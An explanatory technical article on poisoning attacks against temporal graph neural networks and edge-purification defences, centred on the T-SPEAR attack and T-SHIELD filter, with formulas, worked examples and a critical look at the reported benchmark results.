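# Graph purification defences that separate genuine temporal evolution from adversarial edits in dynamic networks

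## Dynamic graphs, attacks on their edges, and what purification tries to undo

A dynamic graph is a network whose nodes and edges change over time. In a record of bank payments, for example, each account is a node and each transfer adds a timestamped edge. Message logs, citation records and wiki edit histories have the same form. Models trained on such records predict which links will appear next or flag nodes that look fraudulent, and they work well largely because they use information about a node's neighbours as well as the node itself.

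An attacker can exploit the same property. Suppose a fraudster controls a handful of accounts and wants a bank's risk model to pass their transfers. The fraudster cannot alter the model, but can send a few small payments to long-standing customers with good ratings when many other payments are going through. The model then computes the risk of the fraudster's accounts partly from these well-rated neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes this trick for credit scoring, and *Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2023) describes injected transactions that lead a model to label fraudulent transfers as legitimate. Both papers use these hypothetical scenarios to motivate experiments on public datasets.

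Planted edges are those an attacker adds, and genuine edges are those that come from the network's real activity. Purification means removing, down-weighting or restoring edges to bring the graph closer to its state before the attack. This is already hard on a static network, and on a dynamic one the defender also has to decide which changes come from real activity.

### Snapshots and event streams

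There are two common ways to store a dynamic graph. A snapshot graph is a sequence of static graphs, one per time step, such as a month. An event-stream graph is a list of timestamped interactions (u, v, t), where u and v are nodes and t is the time. Research papers mostly call these "discrete-time" and "continuous-time" dynamic graphs, respectively. Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020) use these names in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, and *A Hybrid TGN-SEAL Model for Dynamic Graph Link Prediction* (2026) makes the same distinction.

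If account A pays account B on 2, 3 and 29 March, a monthly snapshot graph typically holds one March edge between them. The event stream holds three entries and the gaps between them. It also keeps the order of events, so money that arrives in an account and leaves an hour later looks different from money that leaves first. Rossi and colleagues' format also allows deletions and changes in a node's features, while Lee and colleagues mostly work with plain interactions.

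The data format determines what a defender can judge. If the graph is stored as snapshots, a filter can compare this month's whole graph with last month's, but in a stream it has to judge a single edge at time t from earlier data.

### From past interactions to an edge score

A graph neural network computes a vector for each node by combining the node's own features with messages from its neighbours. A temporal graph neural network (TGNN) does this for a graph that changes, so each vector depends on the time for which it is computed. The most important TGNN here is TGN, which Rossi and colleagues built at Twitter. For each node, TGN keeps a memory, which is a vector that starts at zero and summarises the node's past interactions.

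When u pays v at time t, TGN assembles a message for u:

mᵤ(t) = [ sᵤ(t⁻) ‖ sᵥ(t⁻) ‖ Φ(t − tᵤ⁻) ‖ eᵤᵥ ]

Here sᵤ(t⁻) and sᵥ(t⁻) are the two memories just before the payment, Φ turns the time since u's previous interaction into a vector, eᵤᵥ holds any features of the payment (its amount, for instance), and ‖ joins vectors end to end. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that blends an old state with a new input, then updates the memory:

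sᵤ(t) = GRU( sᵤ(t⁻), mᵤ(t) )

The memory of v changes in the same way. An account that has been inactive for months has a stale memory, so TGN also uses information from the account's neighbours. For account u, an attention layer, which assigns learned weights to its inputs, gathers this information and produces an up-to-date embedding hᵤ(t). A classifier takes hᵤ(t) and hᵥ(t) and returns the edge score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an edge between u and v is at time t.

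Training raises the score for interactions that occurred and lowers it for pairs in which a random node replaces the true partner. The score therefore measures how much an edge resembles the interactions in the training data rather than a random pairing, and does not directly measure whether an attacker planted it. Purification based on such a score can work only if planted edges look more like random pairings than genuine edges do.

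On a dataset of Wikipedia edits, Rossi and colleagues found nearly 4% higher precision with memory than without it, but the model with memory ran at about a third of the speed. Among other TGNNs, JODIE has memory but does not aggregate over neighbours, TGAT attends to neighbours without any memory, and DySAT works on snapshots. It follows from the equations that memory can also spread the effects of an attack. A planted payment enters the memories of both accounts, and their neighbours' embeddings draw on those memories, so one planted edge can shift the scores of many edges that share no account with it.

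### What the attacker changes, and when

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before training. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model with fixed parameters. Jin and colleagues put both into one formula, in which the attacker looks for a perturbed graph that makes the model's predictions as bad as possible. In this formula, the attacks differ only in whether the parameters come from training on the perturbed graph or on the clean one.

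This distinction is less clear for TGNNs. Rossi and colleagues designed TGN's memory to keep updating after training, so a payment planted in a live system has a lasting effect without changing the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues describe their experiments as poisoning, but they plant edges in the training, validation and test data. Their model therefore learns from a corrupted history and makes its test predictions on one. The perturbation rate p sets the attacker's budget as a share of the graph's edges, so p = 0.3 allows up to three planted edges for every ten genuine ones.

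Attackers can add or delete edges. In a payment network, adding them is much easier, because anyone with an account can send money but deleting a transfer requires access to the ledger. Attacks on static graphs also tend to add edges, even when deletion is allowed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found this tendency in the attacks they studied in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that its strongest attacks mostly added edges for every model and defence it examined.

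Wu and colleagues give an example of an attack that both deletes and adds links. They used an algorithm called Nettack to attack node 200, a paper with three links in the citation network Cora-ML. Nettack removed the paper's link to node 1582, which shared some of its features, and added links to nodes 1762 and 350, which shared none. A filter can inspect the two added links, but it can't score the deleted one because that link is no longer in the graph, so deletion is a separate problem for the defender.

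### Three static purifiers

The temporal defences are adapted from purifiers for static graphs. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) describes the general method, which is to score each edge and delete the lowest-scoring ones. Most of the paper's scores depend on two empirical observations, that attackers add edges more often than they remove them and that they tend to connect dissimilar nodes.

**Jaccard filtering** applies the second observation directly. Take two papers and, for each word in a vocabulary, record whether it occurs in them. With M₁₁ for the number of words that occur in both, and M₁₀ and M₀₁ for the numbers that occur in only one of them, the similarity is

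J = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

Two papers with 20 and 15 of the listed words, 5 of them in common, have a similarity of 5/30, or about 0.17. Wu and colleagues first let the model learn a weight for every edge during training. On one attacked node, this changed a wrong prediction with confidence 0.998 to a correct one with confidence 0.912. The learned weights were low for most edges whose endpoints had little in common, so the team stopped learning weights and instead filtered the graph before training by deleting every edge with a similarity of zero.

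Across 40 selected nodes, Nettack reduced accuracy to 2.5% on both Cora-ML and a second citation network, Citeseer, and the filter raised it to 60% and 77.5%, respectively. The filter barely changed accuracy on clean data, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. But these attacks were fixed and designed without regard to the filter, and an attacker who knows about it can choose endpoints that share a feature. The filter also needs binary features, which is why *GUARD* (2022) could not run it on two larger datasets. Nor can it work on a payment log that lists only account numbers, amounts and times, because there are no features to compare.

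**Low-rank approximation** needs no features at all. Write the network as an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 wherever two nodes have a link. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits A into a sum of simple patterns in order of size,

A = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + … , with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

and the purifier keeps only the first r terms. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, introduced this as a defence. The large terms capture broad regularities, such as a group of accounts that all pay the same suppliers. A stray link between two groups that otherwise have no dealings contributes mainly to the small terms, and known attacks do leave their traces there: *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) notes that both Nettack and a related attack, Metattack, change the small singular components and raise the rank of the matrix while leaving the large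 ones intact. Against Nettack, keeping the top ten singular values was enough, according to Jin and colleagues' review.

Truncation has greater drawbacks than Jaccard filtering. Its computation typically grows with the cube of the number of nodes, it produces a dense matrix with a fractional weight for nearly every pair of nodes, and *GUARD* reports a significant drop in accuracy on clean graphs. The drop is to be expected, because the small terms also contain genuine but unusual links, which truncation discards along with the planted ones.

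**Cosine filtering** moves the comparison inside the model. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, compute, at each layer of the network, the cosine similarity of the two endpoints' current representations:

s = hᵤ · hᵥ / (‖hᵤ‖ ‖hᵥ‖)

The defence divides each similarity by the total over the node's neighbours to get a weight, then uses a small learned function with a threshold to cut the edges with the least support. Each layer also carries over part of the previous layer's weights, because training becomes unstable if many edges vanish at once. Unlike the Jaccard filter, this method works with any numerical representation, and the representations improve during training. The claimed gain over earlier defences is 15.3%, which the paper's abstract gives as an average and its introduction as a maximum. The defence still assumes that linked nodes should resemble each other, in their features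 or at least in their structural roles.

### Why one snapshot is not enough

Each of these purifiers scores a pair of nodes without considering when they interact. A monthly transfer from a tenant to a landlord is normal, but the same transfer two years after the tenant moved out, following a long silence, is worth checking. Conversely, an employer's first payment to a new employee links two accounts with no history, but half a year later such payments are routine. A static purifier that merges all interactions into one graph has to give each pair a single score, which for pairs like these will be wrong at one time or another. Lee and colleagues make this argument against static defences and add that rerunning such a purifier after every new interaction would take far too much computation.

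Temporal purifiers therefore judge edges by predictability instead of similarity. They rely on the assumption that genuine change is more predictable from the past than planted edges are. T-SHIELD removes edges that a link predictor rates as unlikely, and TiGer scores new edges against long-term and short-term patterns.

A purifier that treats surprising edges as suspect can flag genuine ones, because people do new things. It can also miss planted edges, because an attacker can use unsurprising ones if those do enough damage. Zhang and Zitnik point out that a defender against poisoning never has the clean graph. For a temporal purifier, this means that the history from which it learns what is normal already contains planted edges. A few scattered ones will probably have little effect, but if planted edges repeat or form a pattern of their own, the predictor may learn them as normal.

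### Measuring the two halves of the assumption

How predictable is genuine change? The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each true edge, Lee and colleagues draw 100 random false ones, let the model rank all 101 by edge score, and take 1 divided by the rank of the true edge. MRR is the average of these values, here multiplied by 100. True edges at ranks 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, an MRR of 53.3. They also report how often the true edge lands in the top ten. For TGN on four public datasets, before any attack, the figures are these:

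| Dataset | What an edge records | Edges | Clean MRR | True edge in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | a user edits a page | 157,474 | 80.5 | 91.3% |
| MOOC | a student opens a course unit | 411,749 | 61.8 | 66.7% |
| Bitcoin-OTC | one trader rates another's trustworthiness | 35,592 | 48.3 | 66.9% |
| UCI | a student messages another | 59,835 | 44.2 | 60.0% |

Even without an attack, four in ten genuine messages on UCI rank below at least ten random pairings. A poor rank is not the same as a low edge score, but a filter that uses these scores will have trouble keeping such messages while discarding planted ones. Wikipedia is a much easier case, so good results there should not be expected to carry over. Difficulty with time is not limited to TGN. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) compares twelve application areas and lists it among the recurring patterns.

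The other half of the assumption is about how well a filter tells planted edges from genuine ones. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random planted edge as more suspicious than a random genuine one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lee and colleagues adapted cosine filtering to TGN by deleting any edge whose endpoints' embeddings hᵤ(t) and hᵥ(t) had a cosine below a threshold. Against their own attack, T-SPEAR, at p = 0.3, the filter's AUROC was close to chance, at 0.474 on Wikipedia, 0.556 on MOOC and 0.518 on UCI.

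Their explanation is that cosine similarity does not suit bipartite graphs, in which every edge joins two different kinds of node (users and pages, or customers and shops) that need not be similar. That is plausible for Wikipedia and MOOC, but it can't be the full explanation. UCI is not bipartite, yet with randomly planted edges the filter did worst there, at 0.495, against 0.605 and 0.633 on the two bipartite datasets.

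Their adaptation of SVD had more mixed results. It merges all the training edges into one static graph and uses the entries of the low-rank approximation to weight each edge's contribution to training. On Wikipedia with 10% random planted edges, this defence lowered MRR from 73.2 to 65.3. On UCI under T-SPEAR at p = 0.3, it raised MRR from 41.6 to 46.5, which is above the 44.2 that undefended TGN scored on clean data. Ignoring time is a handicap in principle, but a defence that does so can evidently still help on some networks.

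### The base-rate problem

AUROC does not account for the number of planted edges, a limitation that precision and recall address. Recall is the share of planted edges that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed edges that were planted.

If a network has 1,000 genuine edges and 300 planted ones (p = 0.3), a filter that removes half of the planted edges and 35% of the genuine ones deletes 150 planted edges and 350 genuine ones. Its recall is 50% and its precision is 150/500, or 30%. The graph shrinks from 1,300 edges to 800, but the planted share falls only from 23% to 19%. For at least half of its deletions to be correct at the same recall, the filter could remove no more than 15% of the genuine edges.

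If the effects of deletions simply add up, removing 150 planted edges at the loss of 350 genuine ones helps only if a planted edge hurts the model, on average, more than about 2.3 times as much as losing a genuine one. That is possible, because attackers choose edges for the damage they do and many genuine edges are redundant. A thirtieth payment to the same supermarket, for example, adds little information to the first twenty-nine. Wu and colleagues' results on clean data show that deleting some genuine edges can do almost no harm, at least in citation networks and with a filter that deletes only the most extreme cases.

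The filter's precision falls as the attack gets smaller. With 100 planted edges, the same filter removes 50 of them and still discards 350 genuine edges, so its precision drops to 12.5%. With no attack, it removes the same 350 genuine edges for no benefit. A defender who cannot tell whether an attack has taken place has to weigh that loss even on days without one.

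## T-SHIELD: removing edges that a link predictor finds unlikely

In March 2024, Lee and colleagues published T-SPEAR, an attack on event-stream graphs, and T-SHIELD, a defence against it. T-SPEAR plants edges to which a link predictor gives very low scores. T-SHIELD trains its own link predictor on the poisoned data and removes the edges with low scores. In *LoReTTA*, Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) say that, as far as they know, T-SPEAR is the first dedicated poisoning attack on event-stream graphs. Earlier attacks on dynamic graphs edited snapshots and could not choose exact timestamps. There was also little work on defences. AdaNet, an earlier method for event streams, could cope with outdated links and noisy node features but did not address planted edges.

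### What the attacker knows and may do

T-SPEAR is designed to make link prediction worse across the whole network, a broader aim than getting a few fraudulent accounts past a risk model. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture or weights but can see the full dataset, including the later portions reserved for validation and testing. Lee and colleagues call this setting realistic because an attacker cannot know the details of the victim's model. Pal and colleagues object to the assumption of full data access because real attackers often see only the training data. They also point out that T-SPEAR never deletes an edge.

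Four constraints are meant to keep the planted edges unnoticeable. The budget constraint (C1) caps their number through the perturbation rate p; on the Wikipedia dataset, p = 0.3 allows 47,242 planted edges. This cap does little to hide the attack, since anyone who counts edits would notice a 30% rise.

The timing constraint (C2) makes planted edges follow the same distribution over time as genuine ones. T-SPEAR places a narrow bell curve over each genuine timestamp, adds up the curves (a method called kernel density estimation) and draws the planted timestamps from the resulting distribution. If a third of the genuine edges fall in one busy week, about a third of the planted ones will too.

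The endpoint constraint (C3) requires each endpoint of a planted edge to appear in the W edges just before it, which rules out dormant accounts. The experiments use W = 1,200. Because the window is measured in edges, its duration varies a lot between datasets. Going by the dataset sizes and durations in Lee and colleagues' appendix, 1,200 edges span on average about two hours on MOOC, six hours on Wikipedia, nearly four days on UCI and two months on Bitcoin-OTC.

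The last constraint (C4) limits each node to N planted edges, because a sudden jump in a node's number of edges is easy to detect. N can change over time with the activity of the network. Each Wikipedia edit also has 172 numerical features, and T-SPEAR draws the features of planted edits from the distribution in the preceding 1,200 edges.

None of this restricts which two nodes a planted edge may join, and T-SPEAR does its damage by choosing those nodes. For example, a planted edit can connect an active user to an active page at a busy hour, without giving either an unusual number of edits, even though the page is far from anything that user has worked on.

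### Planting the lowest-scoring edges

The attacker first trains a surrogate model, a TGN with a link classifier, on the clean data. In the simplest version of the attack, T-SPEAR draws a timestamp, scores all pairs of recently active nodes at that time and adds an edge between the pair with the lowest score. It chooses this pair because an edge the network would almost never produce should most distort what a model learns about the network's evolution.

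Choosing edges one at a time is slow, so the full attack works in batches of W/2 = 600 genuine edges. For each batch, it plants K = ⌊p·600⌋ edges, or 180 at p = 0.3. The candidate endpoints are the nodes in the previous batch, which keeps them within the 1,200-edge window.

Taking the K lowest scores tends to select the same few nodes repeatedly, which concentrates the damage and gives those nodes a suspicious number of new edges. T-SPEAR therefore matches sources to destinations so that each node is used at most once on each side and the sum of the scores is as small as possible. It finds this matching with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems.

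Take two users, A and B, and two pages, X and Y, with these scores:

| | Page X | Page Y |
|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| User B | 0.03 | 0.20 |

A–X and A–Y have the two lowest scores, but both edges involve user A. The possible matchings are A–X with B–Y, whose scores sum to 0.21, and A–Y with B–X, whose scores sum to 0.05. The algorithm picks the second pair, skipping A–X, the least likely edge, to spread the damage over both users.

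One matching may have too few edges to fill the budget. Suppose the previous batch involved 250 users but only 150 pages. A matching then has at most 150 edges, so T-SPEAR runs the algorithm twice (N = 2), excluding the first round's pairs from the second. It then plants the 180 lowest-scoring edges from the pool of up to 300 candidates and assigns the 180 timestamps to them at random.

### How much damage T-SPEAR does

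Lee and colleagues compared T-SPEAR with five simpler attacks under the same four constraints. One links nodes at random, and the others link nodes with few neighbours, few shared neighbours or low PageRank (a measure of a node's importance in the network). At p = 0.3, the MRR of four models on the two bipartite datasets was as follows:

| Model | Wikipedia, clean | Random edges | T-SPEAR | MOOC, clean | Random edges | T-SPEAR |
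|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | 80.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 |
| JODIE | 63.2 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| TGAT | 57.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| DySAT | 66.6 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 18.4 | 14.5 | 14.3 |

Much of the damage comes from the number of planted edges. Random edges alone lower TGN's score on Wikipedia by 14.5 points, and choosing the edges with T-SPEAR lowers it by another 6. Averaged over all models and datasets, T-SPEAR lowers MRR by 18.9%, compared with 16.4% for the best simple attack and 14.7% for random edges.

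In the paper's table, a simpler attack does more damage than T-SPEAR in five of the sixteen combinations of dataset and model, although the text describes T-SPEAR as better in every case. These five combinations all involve JODIE or TGAT. T-SPEAR is always the strongest attack against TGN, the surrogate's architecture. It also remains effective when the surrogate's embedding size is between half and four times the victim's.

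Lee and colleagues attribute the larger effect on TGN and JODIE to their memories, which carry the influence of a planted edge forward in time. The Wikipedia results only partly support this explanation. JODIE loses nearly half its MRR, but TGAT, which has no memory, loses 29%, compared with 25% for TGN.

T-SPEAR is no longer the strongest attack on these benchmarks. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) reports an attack that lowers TGN's score on Wikipedia to 46.3.

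### Filtering with a rising threshold

T-SHIELD starts from the poisoned data and has no clean copy. It trains a TGN and its link classifier in the usual way, except that it keeps deciding which edges to train on:

1. Compute the edge score ŷ of every edge (u, v, t) in the data.
2. Drop the edge if ŷ < τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
3. Train the model on the edges that remain.
4. Raise τ a little and repeat with the updated model.

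The threshold has to move because the scores are unreliable at first. A high threshold early in training would remove many genuine edges simply because the model has not yet learned to recognise them. A low threshold late in training would let through planted edges that the model could by then tell apart. Lee and colleagues therefore raise it from a starting value τₛ to a final value τₑ by cosine annealing, a schedule that moves slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle. They do not print the formula, but the standard form for a rising schedule is

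τ(n) = τₛ + (τₑ − τₛ) · (1 − cos(πn/M)) / 2

where n is the current pass over the data and M the total number of passes. On Wikipedia, τₛ is 0.6 and τₑ is 0.9. With M = 100, the threshold is 0.60 at the start, 0.64 after 25 passes, 0.75 after 50, 0.86 after 75 and 0.90 at the end.

Here is how five edits might fare. The scores are invented, and the thresholds are the ones for Wikipedia.

| Edit | Score at the start (τ = 0.60) | Halfway (τ = 0.75) | At the end (τ = 0.90) |
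|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: an editor returns to a page from yesterday | 0.80, keep | 0.93, keep | 0.97, keep |
| Genuine: the same editor turns to a related page | 0.66, keep | 0.84, keep | 0.92, keep |
| Genuine: a newcomer's first edit | 0.62, keep | 0.76, keep | 0.81, drop |
| Planted: a user and a page with nothing in common | 0.61, keep | 0.35, drop | 0.08, drop |
| Planted: a user and a page on neighbouring topics | 0.64, keep | 0.79, keep | 0.83, drop |

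By the end, the filter has removed both planted edits and one genuine edit. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would have removed all five edits at the start, while a fixed threshold of 0.6 would have missed the last edit. But the newcomer's edit scores 0.81 and the more plausible planted edit scores 0.83, so no threshold, however it is scheduled, can remove that planted edit without also removing the newcomer's.

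The starting threshold of 0.6 is surprisingly high. An untrained classifier usually gives scores close to 0.5, so this threshold would discard nearly every edge on the first pass. The paper does not describe a warm-up period without filtering, but something like it seems necessary in practice.

Filtering edges by score is equivalent to filtering them by training loss, because an observed edge with score ŷ contributes −log ŷ to the loss. A score threshold of 0.9 drops edges with a loss above 0.105, and a threshold of 0.6 drops those with a loss above 0.51. T-SHIELD therefore stops training on the observed edges that the model currently predicts worst, whether they are planted or genuine. If the filter drops all of a user's edges, that user disappears from the training graph.

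This also creates a feedback loop. Training on an edge tends to raise its score, so an edge that survives the filter becomes more likely to survive it again. The loop helps if the early decisions are mostly right. But if many planted edges get through at the start, the model learns to predict them, and their scores rise along with the genuine edges' scores.

Filtering takes little computation compared with the attack. T-SHIELD computes an extra score for each edge, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of edges. T-SPEAR's running time does too, but its time per edge grows with the square of the window W.

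### Keeping embeddings smooth

T-SHIELD adds a penalty to limit the harm from planted edges that pass the filter. If an account's embedding changes sharply from one interaction to the next, a planted edge may be responsible. The temporal smoothness loss discourages such jumps:

L_smooth = − Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ,ₜ₎ Σᵢ w(t − tᵢ⁻) · sim( hᵢ(t), hᵢ(tᵢ⁻) )

The outer sum runs over the edges that survive the filter, and the inner sum runs over each edge's two endpoints, u and v. Node i's previous interaction was at time tᵢ⁻, so hᵢ(t) and hᵢ(tᵢ⁻) are its current and previous embeddings. Their cosine similarity, sim, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The weight w(Δt) = exp(−θΔt), with θ = 0.01, shrinks as the gap between interactions grows, since an account may well have changed after a long time without interacting. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by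 making consecutive embeddings more alike.

The total loss is L = L_link + λ·L_smooth, where L_link is the ordinary link-prediction loss on the surviving edges and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a node interacts again after 10 time units, w = 0.905. Its term in L_smooth is −0.86 if its embedding has barely moved (similarity 0.95) and −0.18 if the similarity has fallen to 0.2. With λ = 0.05, the value for Wikipedia, the larger change adds only 0.034 to the total loss, so the model can still change an embedding quickly if that improves its predictions enough.

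This term's effect depends on the unit of time, which the paper does not give. The dataset timestamps are in seconds. If the loss uses them unscaled, the weight falls to 0.05 after five minutes and to nearly zero after fifteen, so the penalty affects only bursts of activity.

### What the defence recovers

Lee and colleagues split each dataset chronologically, using the first 70% of edges for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. They poisoned all three parts at p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and averaged each result over five runs. They computed test scores only on genuine edges, before any filtering, so T-SHIELD can't improve its score by removing genuine edges that it predicts poorly.

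The table gives MRR at p = 0.3 under T-SPEAR. Its low-rank (SVD) and cosine defences are adapted from static graphs. T-SHIELD-F uses the filter but not the smoothness loss.

| TGN with | Wikipedia | MOOC | UCI | Bitcoin-OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| No defence | 60.0 | 48.2 | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| SVD weights | 58.1 | 50.1 | 46.5 | 48.2 |
| Cosine filter | 59.6 | 45.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
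| T-SHIELD-F | 75.3 | 54.5 | 44.7 | 46.8 |
| T-SHIELD | 76.1 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 47.2 |

T-SHIELD recovers the most on Wikipedia, where it restores 16.1 of the 20.5 points lost to the T-SPEAR attack, or nearly four fifths. On MOOC it restores 5.7 of 13.6 points. T-SPEAR does so little damage on UCI and Bitcoin-OTC that there is not much to restore, and the SVD defence, which ignores time, scores higher than T-SHIELD on both.

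The abstract reports a gain of up to 11.2% over undefended TGN, but in the results 11.2% is the average over three datasets and three perturbation rates. The largest single gain is 27%, on Wikipedia at p = 0.3. Without Wikipedia, the average falls to about 7%.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the filter. Under T-SPEAR, T-SHIELD-F, which uses only the filter, has an average gain of 11.0%, and adding smoothing raises it to 11.2%. Under random edges, smoothing raises the average gain from 5.1% to 5.3%. The version without smoothing does better in three of the nine T-SPEAR settings. Most of the differences between the two versions are no larger than the variation between runs, so the experiments provide little evidence that the smoothness loss matters.

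### How well the filter finds planted edges

A better MRR does not by itself prove that the filter removes the right edges, so Lee and colleagues also report the AUROC at p = 0.3. They do not report precision or recall, but the AUROC under T-SPEAR allows a rough estimate of the losses, shown in the last two columns. The estimate assumes that the suspicion scores of planted and genuine edges follow two bell curves of equal width, that the threshold removes half of the planted edges, and that there are 300 planted edges among 1,000 genuine ones.

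| Dataset | AUROC, random edges | AUROC, T-SPEAR | Genuine edges lost, of 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.850 | 0.864 | about 60 | 71% |
| MOOC | 0.709 | 0.674 | about 260 | 36% |
| UCI | 0.534 | 0.620 | about 330 | 31% |

T-SHIELD's actual thresholds may remove more or fewer edges than this, and real scores seldom follow a normal distribution, but the contrast between the datasets is still large. Most of the edges deleted on Wikipedia would be planted, while on the other two datasets a filter with this AUROC would delete about two genuine edges for every planted one.

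This makes the results on UCI hard to explain as purification. Under random edges, the filter there is barely better than chance (AUROC 0.534), yet T-SHIELD raises MRR from 42.5 to 44.6, slightly above the 44.2 of undefended TGN on clean data. The share of true edges in the top ten exceeds its clean-data value by more. Undefended TGN reaches 60.0% on clean data, while under T-SPEAR at p = 0.3, T-SHIELD reaches 69.5%, the SVD defence 71.0%, and even the cosine filter, which finds planted edges about as well as chance, 64.8%. Lee and colleagues warn that the top-ten share is unstable because they chose each model's settings by MRR.

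If three different defences all beat the clean baseline on a poisoned graph, part of their benefit is probably unrelated to planted edges. Giving less weight to edges that fit badly may make TGN a better model on a small, noisy message log. Running each defence on the unpoisoned UCI data would show whether the scores rise there too.

### How Lee and colleagues set the thresholds

The thresholds differ widely between datasets:

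| Dataset | Starting threshold τₛ | Final threshold τₑ |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MOOC | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| UCI | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On Bitcoin-OTC, tuning left the filter almost switched off, which is reassuring because the attack hardly mattered there. But it also means that no single T-SHIELD setting works everywhere, so a defender has to tune it for each network.

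According to the appendix, the team searched for these values in steps of 0.1 and kept those with the best validation MRR under random edges and T-SPEAR at p = 0.3, the same two attacks that appear in the results. Similar settings worked well for both, so the team used one set of values per dataset, and those values also worked at p = 0.1 and 0.2. A defender could do much the same without knowing which edges are planted, because validation MRR doesn't require those labels. But the paper's claim that T-SHIELD needs no prior knowledge of the attack holds only for the algorithm itself. The experiments do not show what happens if a defender tunes the thresholds on one attack and then faces a different attack or no attack.

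The validation score is biased towards high thresholds when a defence filters edges. It counts only the edges that survive, so raising the threshold can improve the score without improving the model. For example, three edges with true ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give an MRR of 53.3. If the filter drops the third, the MRR rises to 75, although the model is no better. This bias doesn't inflate the test results, which include every genuine edge, but it may lower them by leading to a filter that is too strict.

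Undefended TGN has a different handicap, because training stops when the validation score stops improving and its validation set includes every planted edge. At p = 0.3, nearly a quarter of that score depends on how well the model predicts planted edges. T-SHIELD removes some of these edges first, so its validation score is a better guide to when to stop. This may explain some of its advantage over undefended TGN, and a small trusted validation set would give the undefended model the same benefit.

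### The missing test on clean data

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how T-SHIELD performs without an attack. The clean scores in all the tables are for undefended TGN. Pal and colleagues' later comparison of defences does not provide this result either, since it lists the same clean scores for every defence, 80.5 on Wikipedia and 44.2 on UCI.

T-SHIELD's MRR on clean Wikipedia data can be guessed from its results under attack. Under T-SPEAR, its MRR is 77.1 at p = 0.1, 76.9 at p = 0.2 and 76.1 at p = 0.3. Under random edges it is 77.3, 77.0 and 76.5. A straight line through either set of figures reaches about 77.7 at p = 0, nearly three points below undefended TGN on clean data. This estimate may be too low, because the first planted edges can do more harm than later ones. Undefended TGN loses 9.5 points between p = 0 and p = 0.1 but only 3.7 between p = 0.2 and p = 0.3. Even so,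 tripling the attack rate lowers T-SHIELD's MRR by only about one point, while at the lowest rate it is already more than three points below undefended TGN's clean score. The simplest explanation is that the filter itself removes useful genuine edges. MOOC and UCI show no comparable gap beyond the variation between runs.

If the filter does lower performance by about 2.8 points on clean Wikipedia data, whether to use it depends on how often attacks happen. It raises performance by 16.1 points against a T-SPEAR attack at p = 0.3, so it helps on average if the data are under such an attack more than about 15% of the time. At p = 0.1 the gain is only 6.1 points, and that threshold rises to about 31%.

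### An attack that suits the defence

T-SPEAR and T-SHIELD both select the edges that a link predictor scores lowest, the first to add them and the second to remove them. The attacker and defender use separate models, but both are TGNs with the same default settings, trained on largely the same data. The defender's model will therefore often give low scores to the edges that the attacker's surrogate scored lowest. An attacker trying to get past T-SHIELD would be unlikely to choose this strategy, but T-SPEAR is a fixed attack that Lee and colleagues designed to damage undefended models.

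The filter still misses many planted edges, partly because of how the models are trained. The surrogate learns from clean data, whereas T-SHIELD's model trains on data that contain the planted edges and partly learns to predict them. T-SPEAR also computes its scores for the earliest planted timestamp in each batch and then assigns the timestamps at random, so an edge may be less unlikely when it appears than its score implied. In addition, C3 and C4 rule out some of the most implausible pairs.

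The results under random edges suggest that the match between the attacker's score and the filter's explains only part of T-SHIELD's success. If the filter depended on that match, it should do much worse when the attacker links nodes at random. On UCI it does, with an AUROC of 0.534 for random edges and 0.620 for T-SPEAR's. On Wikipedia the difference is tiny, and on MOOC the filter finds random edges more easily than T-SPEAR's. With T-SHIELD at p = 0.3, TGN's MRR on Wikipedia is also similar under the two attacks, at 76.5 for random edges and 76.1 for T-SPEAR.

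T-SHIELD's good results against random attacks and T-SPEAR do not show how well it works against planted edges that look likely. A TGN's link classifier is trained to give random pairings a low score, and a random attack plants edges of almost the same kind. T-SPEAR searches for even less likely edges, so both attacks plant edges that the classifier has learned to reject.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the other simple attacks from the first experiment damage undefended models, but did not run T-SHIELD against them. Doing so could have widened the test a little. These attacks link nodes with few neighbours or low PageRank without using a link predictor, and on Bitcoin-OTC and UCI some of them degrade JODIE more than T-SPEAR does.

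T-SHIELD would have more difficulty with an attacker who plants only edges that score above the final threshold. On Wikipedia, an edge that scores 0.95 passes the filter at every stage, leaving the smoothness loss as the only protection. Each such edge probably does less damage, because it resembles what the network would produce anyway, but these experiments don't show how much less. T-SHIELD's results against other teams' attacks give more reason for caution. Under LoReTTA, which uses no surrogate model, Pal and colleagues report that TGN with T-SHIELD has an MRR of only about 10 on Wikipedia.

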